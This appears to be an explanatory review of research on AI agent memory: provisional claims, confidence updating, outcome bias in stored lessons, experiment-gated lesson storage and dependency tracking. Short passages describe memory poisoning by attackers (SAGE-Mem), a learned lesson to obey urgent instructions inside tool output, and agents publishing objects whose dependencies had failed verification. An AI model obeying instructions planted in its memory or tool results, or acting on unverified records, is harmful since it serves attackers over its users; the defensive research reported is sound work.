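An agent can store a claim without accepting it as true. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory with three ledgers, one for accepted facts, one for pending claims, and one for superseded facts and rejected claims. The agent chooses one of five actions for each incoming claim.

| Action | New claim | Existing record | Example |
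|---|---|---|---|
| Append | Goes to accepted | Stays the same | The guidelines give a deadline that memory lacks |
| Revise | Goes to accepted | Moves to history | The cap has fallen from 15% to 12% |
| Ignore | Disappears | Stays the same | A message repeats the 12% cap |
| Reject | Goes to rejected | Stays the same | An outdated web page gives 15% as the current cap |
| Defer | Goes to pending | Stays the same | A colleague has heard that the cap will rise |

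Agents can't easily learn when to defer judgment by checking whether they answer later questions correctly. Suppose someone reports that Mia may get a promotion. An agent that discards the report will answer questions about her current job just as well as one that stores the report as pending. The difference matters only when a question or new evidence about the promotion arrives.

Xiao and colleagues therefore compare memories instead of answers during training. Their method, MemTact, tries all five actions on the same starting memory and scores each action $a$ by how closely the result matches the memory that human annotators chose:

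$$Q(a) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{3} \omega_\ell\, S_\ell\big(M^{a}_{\ell},\, M^{*}_{\ell}\big)$$

Here $M^a_\ell$ is ledger $\ell$ after the action, $M^*_\ell$ is the annotators' version, $S_\ell$ measures how closely the two match, and $\omega_\ell$ is the ledger's weight. The accepted ledger has the highest weight because its contents affect later answers most directly.

In a test of 542 updates, MemTact got the contents of all three ledgers exactly right 66.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the best other system. Of the records it wrote to the accepted ledger, 25.3% did not belong there, compared with at least 28.4% for every other system. MemTact also correctly kept 55 of 101 rejected claims on file, compared with 54. All the systems ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model, so current models may do better.

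The main comparison gives every system the same three ledgers, so it doesn't measure how much a pending ledger helps. The pending claims are also facts from conversations, which a later message could settle. A judgment such as "Open with the impact story" might stay pending forever. None of the five actions removes an item that has been pending too long, so a system for judgments would have to add one.

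Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, use the word "provisional" in a stricter sense than this one. Their system stores provisional lessons but leaves them out of the ordinary search, so the agent normally doesn't see them. A language model decides which lessons become active by scoring the trajectory behind them from 1 to 5 on task completion, consistency with the evidence, valid execution and likely usefulness elsewhere. With one reading of the trajectory, the combined score is

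$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \frac{v_j - 1}{4}$$

where $v_j$ is the score on criterion $j$. A lesson becomes active only if $R$ is at least 0.70 and a separate confidence score is at least 0.60.

In the paper's example, an agent filtered a table of users, edited the first visible row and received a confirmation, but never checked that the row belonged to the right user. The model gave the attempt scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2, so $R$ is about 0.44. The resulting lesson, to check whose row it is before editing, was stored as provisional. It seems sensible even though the attempt scored badly. Every lesson from an attempt starts with the same scores, including any that mix facts with advice, so $R$ can't be used to tell which part of a mixed lesson to doubt.

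Hiding provisional lessons also keeps the agent from testing advice that it can only evaluate by using. If the agent never sees "open with the impact story", it can't act on the lesson and gather evidence about it. Something else would have to promote the lesson, such as a similar lesson from a later success or a person's decision. It is reasonable to hide a warning about editing a live database until somebody has checked it. But a mistake in a proposal's opening probably does little harm, so the agent can use that advice with its provisional label and record what happens.

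The evidence for MemGuard comes from terminal, software and web tasks, where tools give the agent frequent feedback. The researchers checked 800 of the scoring model's decisions by hand and found that it had wrongly accepted 60 trajectories. MemGuard blocked 38 of the resulting lessons before they became active. Of the other 22, the agent later retrieved 18 and acted on 12, and six were linked to a failed task.

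This is decent evidence that checks after the initial verdict can catch errors, but several mechanisms did the blocking, including confidence thresholds and checks for conflicts with other lessons. In a separate test on WebArena, removing all lesson management lowered the success rate from 58.4% to 52.0%. None of the ablations removes only the provisional state, so its contribution is unknown.

### Combining several confirmations

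*Belief Memory* (2026) gives a general argument for keeping uncertainty in memory. An agent must infer a user's preference from what the user says and does, which is only partial evidence. Yet memory systems commonly turn this evidence into one conclusion and store it as true. Decision theorists instead use a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possibility given everything observed so far. For the grant-writing agent, the possibilities might be that the panel favours an early impact story, that it favours a different opening, or that the opening makes no difference.

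A stored probability needs a rule for updating it. One standard rule, called noisy-OR, gives each confirmation $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is the chance that this confirmation alone would be enough to establish the judgment. The judgment remains unestablished only if every confirmation falls short. If the confirmations fall short independently of one another, the combined confidence is

$$c = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - w_i)$$

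Five confirmations with a weight of 0.3 each give a confidence of $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$. That would be reasonable if five people with separate experience of the foundation had each recommended the impact story. If all five were repeating one fundraising blog, they would be right or wrong together, and the confidence should stay at 0.3. If the five included only two independent sources, the confidence would be $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$.

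The software should therefore group confirmations by their original source before applying the rule, as GovMem does. This requires storing the source of each confirmation, because a count of five is not enough to work out whether the answer should be 0.30, 0.51 or 0.83.

Noisy-OR also cannot lower a confidence. An agent that counts every favourable remark and ignores rejections will approach certainty about almost anything, so contrary evidence needs a separate rule. Hindsight's rule can lower a confidence, but it does not adjust for shared sources. With a step of 0.15, five reinforcing facts would raise confidence in an opinion from 0.3 to the maximum of 1, even if all five came from the same blog.

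Hindsight's store of experiences adds another risk because it includes the agent's own recommendations, such as "I recommended Yosemite National Park to Alice for hiking", and the published rule doesn't exclude them as evidence. A grant-writing agent built this way could recommend the impact story to a colleague, store that recommendation, and then count it as evidence in favour of the impact story.

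### Which events may raise confidence

Whether an event should count as a confirmation depends on whether it would have been less likely if the judgment were wrong. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds. If $J$ means that the judgment is right and $E$ is the event, then

$$\frac{P(J \mid E)}{P(\neg J \mid E)} = \frac{P(J)}{P(\neg J)} \times \frac{P(E \mid J)}{P(E \mid \neg J)}$$

When the event is equally likely either way, the last fraction is 1 and the confidence should stay the same. An agent with "open with the impact story" in its prompt will probably follow that advice, and may well repeat it in its next lesson, even if it is useless. Reuse and repetition therefore shouldn't raise confidence.

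A funded proposal is better evidence, but still weak. Suppose 30% of the charity's proposals would succeed if the advice were right and 25% if it were wrong. One success would then raise confidence in the advice from 50% to about 55%, and one rejection would instead lower it to about 48%. Five successes in a row would raise it to about 71%, if nothing else about the proposals had changed. These rates are invented, but when many things affect a decision, a single outcome should change confidence by much less than the 0.15 in Hindsight's example.

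Applied to the grant advice, this reasoning gives the following rules:

| Event | Effect on confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the advice again | None | The advice was in its prompt |
| The agent reads the lesson and later writes the same advice | None | It may only be restating the lesson |
| The same model rereads the trajectory and agrees | Little or none | It may repeat the same misreading |
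| Several blogs recommend impact stories | One small increase per original source | They may copy one another, and they describe funders in general |
| The foundation funds a proposal that follows the advice | A small increase | The proposal may have won for other reasons |
| A programme officer recommends the opening in writing | A large increase, for this foundation only | The officer knows things that the agent doesn't |
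| The charity's director approves the advice | Depends on the director's reasons | Approval may only give permission to use it |

Human approval of a lesson can be evidence for it or only permission to use it. A director who has sat on the foundation's panels adds evidence when she approves the advice, but one who glances at the lesson and sees nothing objectionable has only authorised its use. The record should therefore include the person's reason for approving, or at least keep "approved for use" separate from "supported by experience".

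A record of successful reuse can also mislead. MemGuard's search ranks lessons partly by this record. Higher-ranked lessons are used more and can then accumulate more successes, including on tasks the agent would have solved without them. Comparing attempts with and without a lesson would be fairer, but it requires deliberate trials.

Strict rules for promoting observations to beliefs can make an agent worse at legitimate tasks. *Before It Persists* describes SAGE-Mem, a defence against attackers who plant false content in an agent's memory. SAGE-Mem can store an observation as evidence, but promotes it to a belief only if the observation has enough independent support and nothing conflicts with it. In one test, SAGE-Mem kept out all the planted content that the researchers tracked. But it scored 0.460 on completing legitimate tasks during the attacks, compared with 0.642 for a defence that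 acts when the agent retrieves memories.

An agent that is not under attack may lose less than this, but the result still supports letting an agent use low-risk advice before that advice is promoted. If every judgment had to meet SAGE-Mem's standard before the grant-writing agent could read it, the agent might have no advice to follow for years.

### Confidence scores or named statuses

The numerical confidence a language model states may be poorly calibrated. A score of 0.8 is calibrated if about 80% of the judgments with that score turn out to be right. Hindsight's prompt simply asks the model for a number between 0 and 1, and Latimer and colleagues do not test whether opinions with high scores are right more often than opinions with low ones.

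The objection is hard to answer for judgments because measuring calibration requires knowing which ones were right, and the agent treated them as judgments because it couldn't check them. A developer could use tests to calibrate a model's scores on programming tasks, but would be guessing that the calibration also holds for grant proposals.

In MemGuard, Wang and colleagues compared nearly 52,000 of the scoring model's decisions about task completion with official benchmark results. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 88.1%, and it wrongly passed 9.3% of failed attempts. These figures measure how well the model recognised success, not how often its lessons were good advice for other tasks.

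MemGuard's confidence score also largely measures how well up to three readings of the same trajectory agree in their labels, scores and reasons. Wang and colleagues point out that these readings are not independent verifiers, so all three may make the same mistake.

An agent can label each judgment with one of a few named statuses instead of a numeric confidence score, and define each status so that a person can check it against the record. "Untested" could mean that the agent has no outcomes for the advice yet, and "tried" that it has at least one. "Supported" could require two independent sources or a trial, and "disputed" could mean that the evidence points both ways. A person can verify that advice is untested, but not that its confidence should be 0.62 rather than 0.55.

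Some of MemGuard's results suggest that agents perform almost as well with simpler records. Reducing the stored assessment to a label and a confidence score lowered success by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points across four benchmarks. Scoring trajectories on a 10-point scale instead of a 5-point one made almost no difference, while a 3-point scale lowered success by 1.3 points on WebArena and 1.1 on Mind2Web, another set of website tasks. But the simplified record still included a numerical confidence score, so these results only indirectly support using statuses alone.

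The status "tried" might cover both advice that has succeeded once and advice that has succeeded in nine of ten attempts, and an agent with hundreds of lessons needs some way to rank them. It can store the evidence next to the status, such as "followed in four proposals, one funded", with a link to each decision. The software can calculate a score from these entries when it needs one, and recalculate it if two confirmations turn out to come from the same source.

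## Testing a judgment by acting on it

A record such as "followed in four proposals, one funded" shows that the agent followed a piece of advice, but not that the advice helped. To find out, the agent would have to compare those proposals with similar ones written without it. Such comparisons can settle questions that the agent can't answer by checking documents, but they usually take far more attempts than the agent has made when it writes the lesson.

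### Lessons written after bad luck

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even though chance can make a good decision fail or a bad one succeed. Psychologists call this outcome bias. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether the lessons agents write carry the same error into their next decision.

The test used 256 invented worlds, each with a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two interchangeable tools. In a log of 180 to 365 runs per tool, the better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. Nakayashiki assigned these outcomes, so they gave no new evidence about the tools. A model then wrote a lesson about the run, using slightly adapted versions of ReasoningBank's instructions, which differ for successes and failures. A fresh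 session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It had the full log, the result of the previous run and one item from memory.

In one sample log, the tools had succeeded in 202 and 145 of 240 runs. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, which is no reason to switch. Yet after a chance failure of the better tool, the 11 models chose the worse one in 11.6% of runs on average when they had the lesson from that failure. With an irrelevant note in its place, they did so in 0.4% of runs, and with a lesson from a success also in 0.4%. To isolate the effect of the lesson, Nakayashiki subtracted the differences that also appeared after a reported success:

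$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before the main run, so the result is unlikely to come from choosing a favourable comparison afterwards.

Some of the choices behind the 11.2-point effect may not be mistakes. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the logs that included a sentence stating that failures were independent one-off events. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where a model could reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken. Lessons from a lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect. Models chose that tool again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

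The models differed widely in how often they chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance. The table shows these rates, including those for lessons written under two changed sets of instructions.

| Model | Lesson, ReasoningBank's instructions | Lesson, with an added note on judging decisions | Lesson, same instructions for all outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
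| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen and DeepSeek account for just over half the average effect. Each model read only its own lessons, so the results don't show whether Claude Opus, for example, writes better lessons or reads bad ones more sceptically.

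The added note tells the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. It lowered the average from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other change gives the writer the same instructions after successes and failures, including an instruction to say so if nothing needs to change. This lowered the average to 3.1%. By the study's rule for an improvement, the note helped three of the six most affected models and the shared instructions helped five. Neither change clearly helped Mistral.

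Adopting either change on this evidence is risky. No failure in the study meant that a tool had really broken, so instructions that made a model ignore all failures would have looked excellent. Someone would have to test both changes with tools that do break.

Nakayashiki quotes three of the lessons that led a model to the worse tool. All three recommend switching tools when one fails during a run, but the models applied this to their first choice in the next run, where it doesn't fit. Checking the factual claims in such a lesson wouldn't catch the problem, because the tool did fail. In a lesson about a similar failure, Claude Opus wrote, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)", and advised keeping the better tool.

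Planting a bad command in memory would also have missed the problem in some models. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 both often followed lessons from chance failures, but when the memory item was a bare order to use the worse tool, Kimi K3 never obeyed it and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers.

The study covers only one step, in which each model read one lesson once and named a tool that was never run. The lesson had almost no effect when the previous run had succeeded, with models choosing the worse tool in 0.2% of runs. The study did not test a memory item that restated the failure without giving advice, so reading about the failure twice might explain part of the effect.

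### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the agent had no log and had to find the better tool by trying both. The usual standard is a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the agent needs about this many runs with each tool:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

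The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. To tell a tool that succeeds 85% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time, the agent needs about 47 runs with each:

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.1275 + 0.24)}{0.25^2} \approx 46.2$$

It needs about 900 runs with each to tell 85% from 80%. That difference is a fifth as large but takes almost 20 times as many runs to detect.

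Running each tool once is close to useless for judging which is better. With success rates of 85% and 60%, both tools give the same result 57% of the time, the better tool alone succeeds 34% of the time, and the worse one alone succeeds 9% of the time.

Suppose again that the right opening would raise a grant proposal's chance of funding from 25% to 30%. To detect the difference, the charity would need about 1,250 proposals with each opening. If it sends 20 a year, the experiment would take 125 years.

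Software agents can repeat a task much more easily, and even a few repeats improve their lessons. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that makes eight attempts at a task before writing anything to memory. An agent can't tell from a single failure whether its strategy was bad or it carried out a good strategy badly, but several attempts can show which mistakes recur and what the successful attempts did differently.

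In one experiment on WebArena, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64.2% of tasks with no memory. Lessons that summarised each attempt separately reduced this to 61.3%, while lessons that compared the attempts raised it to 70.1%. The two kinds of lesson may also have differed in number and length, so comparing attempts may not explain the whole gap between them.

The mix of successes and failures in a batch also seems to matter. Success rose by 23.0 points on tasks that received lessons from mostly successful batches, 13.0 points with lessons from mostly failed ones, and only 3.3 points when every attempt in the batch had failed. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and tasks related to an unsolved one may simply be hard. Still, it makes sense that an agent would learn little about what works from a batch with no successes.

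Agents can also do better by repeating a task without storing any lessons, and this improvement is easy to mistake for learning. With no memory, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts on four of the WebArena sites but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. Song and colleagues therefore argue that a system that learns from experience should have to beat plain retries with the same budget. However, an agent can only benefit from retries if it has some way to find out which attempt worked.

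### A gate that tries each lesson before storing it

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, describe Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), a write gate that runs experiments. After a task, a model rewrites the lesson as a hypothesis with four parts. One of their examples concerns booking flights:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The user asks for a round trip and gives the origin, the destination and both dates |
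| Behaviour change | Select the round-trip option and fill in both dates before searching |
| Expected effect | The booking contains an outbound and a return flight |
| Verifier | A program that checks the booking database |

The system applies the lesson temporarily and runs each test case with and without it. By default, it uses eight cases where the lesson should help, chosen to look different from the original task. Another 16 are meant to expose overreach, for example by resembling the original task but calling for different behaviour. The last 16 are cases the agent already solves.

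If $\Delta_h(x)$ is the change in the verifier's score on case $x$ when the agent uses lesson $h$, the gate calculates three numbers. The gain $\widehat{G}$ is the average change on the cases where the lesson should help. The failure rate $\widehat{P}_{\mathrm{fail}}$ is the share of overreach cases in which the score fell or the expected effect did not occur. The damage $\widehat{D}_{\mathrm{reg}}$ is the average loss on cases the agent already solved. The gate stores the lesson only if

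$$\widehat{G}(h) \ge 0.03, \qquad \widehat{P}_{\mathrm{fail}}(h) \le 0.05, \qquad \widehat{D}_{\mathrm{reg}}(h) \le 0.01$$

If each case runs once and either passes or fails, a single failure among 16 is a rate of 6.25%, which is too high to meet these thresholds. The lesson therefore has to add at least one net success in eight cases, cause no failures in the 16 overreach cases, and lose none of the 16 solved cases.

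If a lesson has enough gain but too many failures, the system tests it once more, provided a narrower precondition would exclude the failures. For example, one agent had learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The lesson raised the score by 10.4 points where it should help, but failed 3 of 16 overreach cases, which included requests to create a second event. The system limited the lesson to requests to change the time of exactly one matching event. The gain fell to 7.6 points and the failures to zero, so the gate stored the lesson.

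The gate rejected a lesson to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. With the lesson, the agent scored higher on several test cases but failed 5 of the 16 overreach cases, and no narrower precondition cleanly separated these failures from the rest.

In one run, the gate stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that helped on similar tasks but had an average failure rate of 22.8% on the overreach cases. A gate that tested only for improvement on similar tasks would have stored them.

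Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. They counted a stored lesson as harmful if it lowered results on tasks outside the tests. All rows use the model DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Version | WebArena tasks solved | Failure rate on overreach cases | Harmful lessons among those stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 39.8% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| No overreach cases | 37.4% | 18.6% | 10.6% |
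| No already-solved cases | 38.2% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing of preconditions | 37.1% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Free-text lessons without the four parts | 35.6% | 16.7% | 11.3% |
| A language model's opinion instead of the verifier | 36.7% | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| ACE, which adds entries to a playbook | 26.4% | 11.6% | 7.9% |

The lead over ACE was also large on AppWorld, at 78.8% against 68.2%. Without the overreach cases, the share of harmful lessons almost tripled, but the success rate fell by only 2.4 points. A developer who watched only the success rate could easily miss the increase in harmful lessons.

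The exact figures warrant caution. The share of harmful lessons ranges from 1.9% to 13.1% across 14 benchmarks and is above 5% on 10 of them, but Tang and colleagues don't explain how this fits with 3.6% overall. The models are also old, and their 39.8% on WebArena is far below what GPT-5.6 Sol scored without any memory in the tests of *Hippo*. A stronger model might write fewer harmful lessons, which would leave less for the gate to catch.

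Passing all 16 cases also doesn't show that a lesson rarely fails. A lesson that causes trouble in 17% of overreach cases would still pass all 16 about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence, a lesson would have to pass 59 cases without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for stored lessons, but only for a stricter version of the gate that allows for sampling error. Their main experiments used the raw rates.

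FGSE needs fewer cases than the tool comparison because it runs each case both with and without the lesson, which removes much of the variation between cases. But it can use only cases for which a verifier returns a stable score, and verifiers can also be wrong. Song and colleagues found that WebArena sometimes marked "N/A" correct when the agent had not finished searching. In their system, storing lessons based only on success labels, without a judge to check the reasoning, lowered success by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website.

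The agent could fill in three of the four parts for "open with the impact story". The precondition is a proposal to this foundation's community grants programme, the behaviour is to put the story first, and the expected effect is that more proposals win. But the agent has no verifier for that effect. A program could check that the draft opens with a story, but that would only confirm that the agent had followed the advice. Writing the parts down is still useful because it shows what the advice predicts and where it applies.

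### Advice that prevents its own correction

Some advice stops the agent from collecting the evidence that would refute it, as with the API call that Du's agent wrongly avoided. A mistaken belief that a tool is good is easier to correct, because the agent keeps using the tool and sees the failures.

Chance failures can also easily lead an agent to store advice to avoid something. A tool that succeeds 85% of the time has an 80% chance of failing at least once in its first ten runs. An agent that gives up on a tool after one failure would probably abandon this one early and never find out how good it is. In Nakayashiki's study, chance failures changed the models' choices, while lucky successes hardly did. The study followed only a single choice, so it doesn't show whether the models would have kept avoiding the tool.

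The advice to keep the budget to one page also prevents its own correction, even though it doesn't contain the word "avoid".

The only way to test a lesson that warns against a tool is to try the tool now and then. Before FGSE stores a lesson, it includes runs without it, in which the agent is free to use that tool. Once the lesson is in use, FGSE removes it if its expected effect fails to appear too often. An agent that avoids one tool and succeeds with another would never trigger this check, so a developer would have to schedule new runs with the lesson switched off.

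Such trials cause extra failures when the agent's judgment is correct. Suppose the agent uses a tool that succeeds 85% of the time and avoids one that succeeds 60% of the time. Testing the avoided tool 47 times would cause, on average, about 12 more failures than using the usual tool for those runs. But if the agent has mistaken the worse tool for the better one and never tests that belief, it can expect 250 avoidable failures over 1,000 runs.

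Whether the trials are worthwhile depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong and how often the agent will use the answer. Let $q$ be the probability that the avoided option is actually the better one, $n$ the number of trials, $N$ the number of later runs and $d$ the difference in success rates. If the trials give the right answer, the expected gain exceeds the expected cost when

$$q\,N\,d > (1-q)\,n\,d, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{n}{N}$$

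With 47 trials and 1,000 later runs, testing is worthwhile if the chance that the advice is wrong is more than about 4.5%. With 1,250 grant proposals as trials and only 50 later proposals, testing would be worthwhile only if the charity were 96% sure that its current practice was wrong, and at that point it might as well change the practice without testing.

This calculation assumes that a failure does the same harm whichever option caused it. An agent shouldn't retest a warning about deleting customer records on the live database, even rarely, but it may be able to use a copy. Where failures do little harm, the agent can spread out the trials. Using the avoided tool in one run out of 20 limits the harm per week, but collecting 47 trials then takes 940 runs. A new version of the tool is a good time for a few extra trials, since the old failures may no longer be relevant.

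### Judgments without a verifier

The grant-writing agent can still record whether each proposal won, even though it learns the result late. It should store each proposal's opening, amount requested and programme before the decision arrives, because afterwards it may remember the losing proposals as weaker than they were. If the agent chooses the opening at random, it won't accidentally use the impact story mostly for its best projects.

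Even then, with about 20 proposals of each kind, the funding rate would have to rise from 25% to about 65% for the charity to detect the change reliably, and no opening paragraph is likely to have that large an effect. The agent could use earlier results, such as whether a proposal passes the first screening. But screening may depend mostly on eligibility, in which case the agent would learn little about openings.

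Asking people to compare proposals can give an answer within days. The agent writes two versions of a proposal that differ only in the opening, and readers who don't know which version follows the advice choose the one they would rather fund. If 75% of such readers prefer the impact story, about 29 independent choices are enough to distinguish this from an even split, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before. If 65% prefer it, about 85 are needed. Ten choices by the same reader don't count as ten independent choices, because that reader may like stories in general.

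This tests whether readers prefer the opening, not whether the foundation's panel will fund the proposal. Former panel members would be better readers than the charity's own staff, who already know and like its work. A language model could compare thousands of pairs, but in FGSE a model's judgment was a poor substitute for the verifier, even in tasks with clear criteria for success.

Expert review needs fewer people but depends more on each of them. A former programme officer may know that the panel reads the budget before anything else, which blind comparisons would not reveal. The charity should ask for her opinion of the March proposal before telling her it was rejected. Otherwise she may find a fault to explain the rejection, as Nakayashiki's models did when a sound choice of tool failed by chance.

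If she says that the panel scores the budget separately, the agent can check that against the scoring guide.

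## Using and revising a split lesson later

When the charity next applies to the foundation, the agent searches its memory and finds the split lesson, whose parts now have different statuses. The software has to decide which parts go into the model's prompt and how to label them. An untested but reasonable layout would be:

> The overhead cap is confirmed at 12% (2026 guidelines, checked in June). The reason the foundation turned down the March proposal is unknown. The advice to open with the impact story and the advice to keep the budget to one page are both untested and apply only to this programme.

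The confirmed rule comes first because every draft has to follow it. The unknown cause has its own line because the model might otherwise invent one. Each piece of advice includes its status and scope, so a search can't return it without them. The old 15% cap stays in the store for questions about the past, and so do the links between claims and advice.

Some evidence supports hiding the links. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested a memory system called Tether with an agent that publishes software and similar objects. The agent may publish an object only if the object and everything it depends on, such as a signing key, pass verification. Tether stores past verdicts with links to the exact versions they depend on. If someone revokes a key, Tether follows the links and shows every dependent verdict as "null", meaning unsettled.

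With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the objects that had a failed dependency. When the researchers instead showed it the records behind each verdict and let it work out the consequences, it published 2.6% of such objects and used 55% more tokens, though it made slightly fewer checks.

When its memory had no links, the agent published 62% of these objects. The search had usually returned the old verdict but no record of the failure. Even when the prompt included such a record, the agent published 199 of the 318 objects it decided on without a check. Having software trace the consequences of a failure is therefore safer than relying on the model to identify them.

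### Reopening advice when a claim fails

Tether uses the idea behind the truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979. This is a program that records the reasons for each belief and withdraws the belief when those reasons fail. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the idea to agents' memories with two changes. A memory can have one of several statuses instead of only "in" or "out", and a withdrawn memory stays on file because it may still answer a question about the past.

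For lessons, each judgment $j$ needs a list $\mathcal{J}(j)$ of the sets of claims that could justify it. A workable rule is

$$\text{usable}(j) \iff \text{some set } S \in \mathcal{J}(j) \text{ contains no contradicted claim}$$

Under a stricter rule that required support for every claim in the set, the agent could never have used the budget advice, because nobody knows why the foundation turned down the March proposal.

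Suppose the agent had confirmed that the guidelines allowed a one-page budget, and the foundation then publishes a new edition that requires three pages. The lesson changes as follows:

| Part of the lesson | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guidelines allow a one-page budget | Supported | Contradicted | The new edition requires three pages |
| Keep the budget to one page | Untested | Withdrawn | Every set of claims behind it includes the one above |
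| Open with the impact story | Untested | Untested | It doesn't depend on the budget's length |
| The budget's length caused the March rejection | Unresolved | Unresolved | New rules don't explain a decision made under the old ones |
| The overhead cap is 12% | Supported | Unresolved | The agent has to look up the cap in the new edition |

The record for the impact story lists new guidelines as a reason for an early review, so the agent should also look for any rule about openings. If it finds none, the advice stands. *TRACE* (2026), a memory design for multi-agent systems, separates these two steps. It first identifies old statements that a new observation might affect, then checks whether the observation makes them unusable. In its example, a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination.

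When a factual claim fails, an agent can err by keeping advice that depended on it or by dropping advice that has other support. If the agent corrects the page rule but leaves "keep the budget to one page" in memory, the next proposal may break the rules. Suppose also that the old guidelines suggested opening with a story, the new ones don't, and a programme officer once recommended it by email. An agent that withdraws everything linked to a failed claim would drop this advice, even though the email is still a reason to follow it.

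Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, measured both errors. Their system, StateGraph, uses a model to classify each possible link between two statements by what would happen to the second if the first failed and all other evidence stayed the same. The link is strict if the second statement would fail, and weak if its truth would become uncertain or other evidence would still establish it. StateGraph withdraws a statement only when a strict link fails and no independent support remains. If a weak link fails and nothing else supports the statement, StateGraph marks it uncertain.

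The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives an F1 score for finding statements that should be withdrawn and the rate of over-invalidation (withdrawing too much).

| Version | F1 | Over-invalidation |
|---|---|---|
| Full StateGraph | 79.5% | 5.2% |
| Doesn't ask whether the statement would still hold | 65.9% | 19.0% |
| Doesn't look for other support | 68.2% | 21.0% |
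| Withdraws every dependent statement it reaches | 62.8% | 25.0% |
| Doesn't follow links to later consequences | 45.6% | 7.0% |

The full system also failed to withdraw 10.8% of what it should have, compared with 29.6% for its closest competitor among existing memory systems. However, the researchers wrote the 50 test cases themselves and no longer know how many times they ran each version. The same model proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, so it can repeat a mistake at every step. Human annotators' agreement on the type of dependency was only 0.56 (Cohen's kappa), so whether a piece of advice strictly depends on a claim is itself partly a judgment.

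Missing links are a bigger problem. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program that checks conversations and finds every recorded dependent of a withdrawn premise, but no such program can follow an unrecorded link. In one test of Tether, when users stated the dependencies in the same session as the verdicts, the model recorded all the links and the agent published 0.6% of the objects with a failed dependency. When users mentioned the dependencies only in a later session, the model recorded 65.8% of the links and the agent published 22.1% of such objects. An agent should therefore record what its advice depends on when it writes the lesson, while the trajectory is still available.

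A cruder method that needs no links is to have the software mark every earlier verdict as unsettled after any failure. This was as safe as Tether for objects with a failed dependency, but it took 32% more checks. It would work badly for judgments, because the agent can't restore "open with the impact story" by running a check. One change to the guidelines could leave the agent with no usable advice.

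### Deciding what to check before acting

An agent with hundreds of stored claims can't recheck all of them before every step. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases what to check on the action the agent is about to take. A 60-day-old address may be good enough for mailing routine documents, but the agent should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

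AMV-Guard is a gate between the agent's plan and any action that would change something. First, a language model and a set of rules based on the tools' documentation list the action's premises, which are the claims that must be true for it to go well. A statistical model then estimates how likely each premise is to be wrong, using features such as its age, its source and any conflicting records. Finally, the gate compares the expected losses from acting, checking and abstaining. After each check, it updates the estimates and compares again. If a check refutes a premise, the agent has to make a new plan.

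Let $\theta$ be the loss from acting on a false premise, $\kappa$ the cost of abstaining and $c$ the cost of a check. In a simple version with one premise and one available check, the expected cost of checking first is

$$c + \pi \min(\theta p^{+}, \kappa) + (1-\pi)\min(\theta p^{-}, \kappa)$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the check confirms the premise, and $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the probabilities that the premise is false after a confirming and a refuting result. Suppose an address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check is right 90% of the time and costs 0.1, and abstaining costs 1. Then $\pi = 0.82$, $p^{+} \approx 1.2\%$ and $p^{-} = 50\%$.

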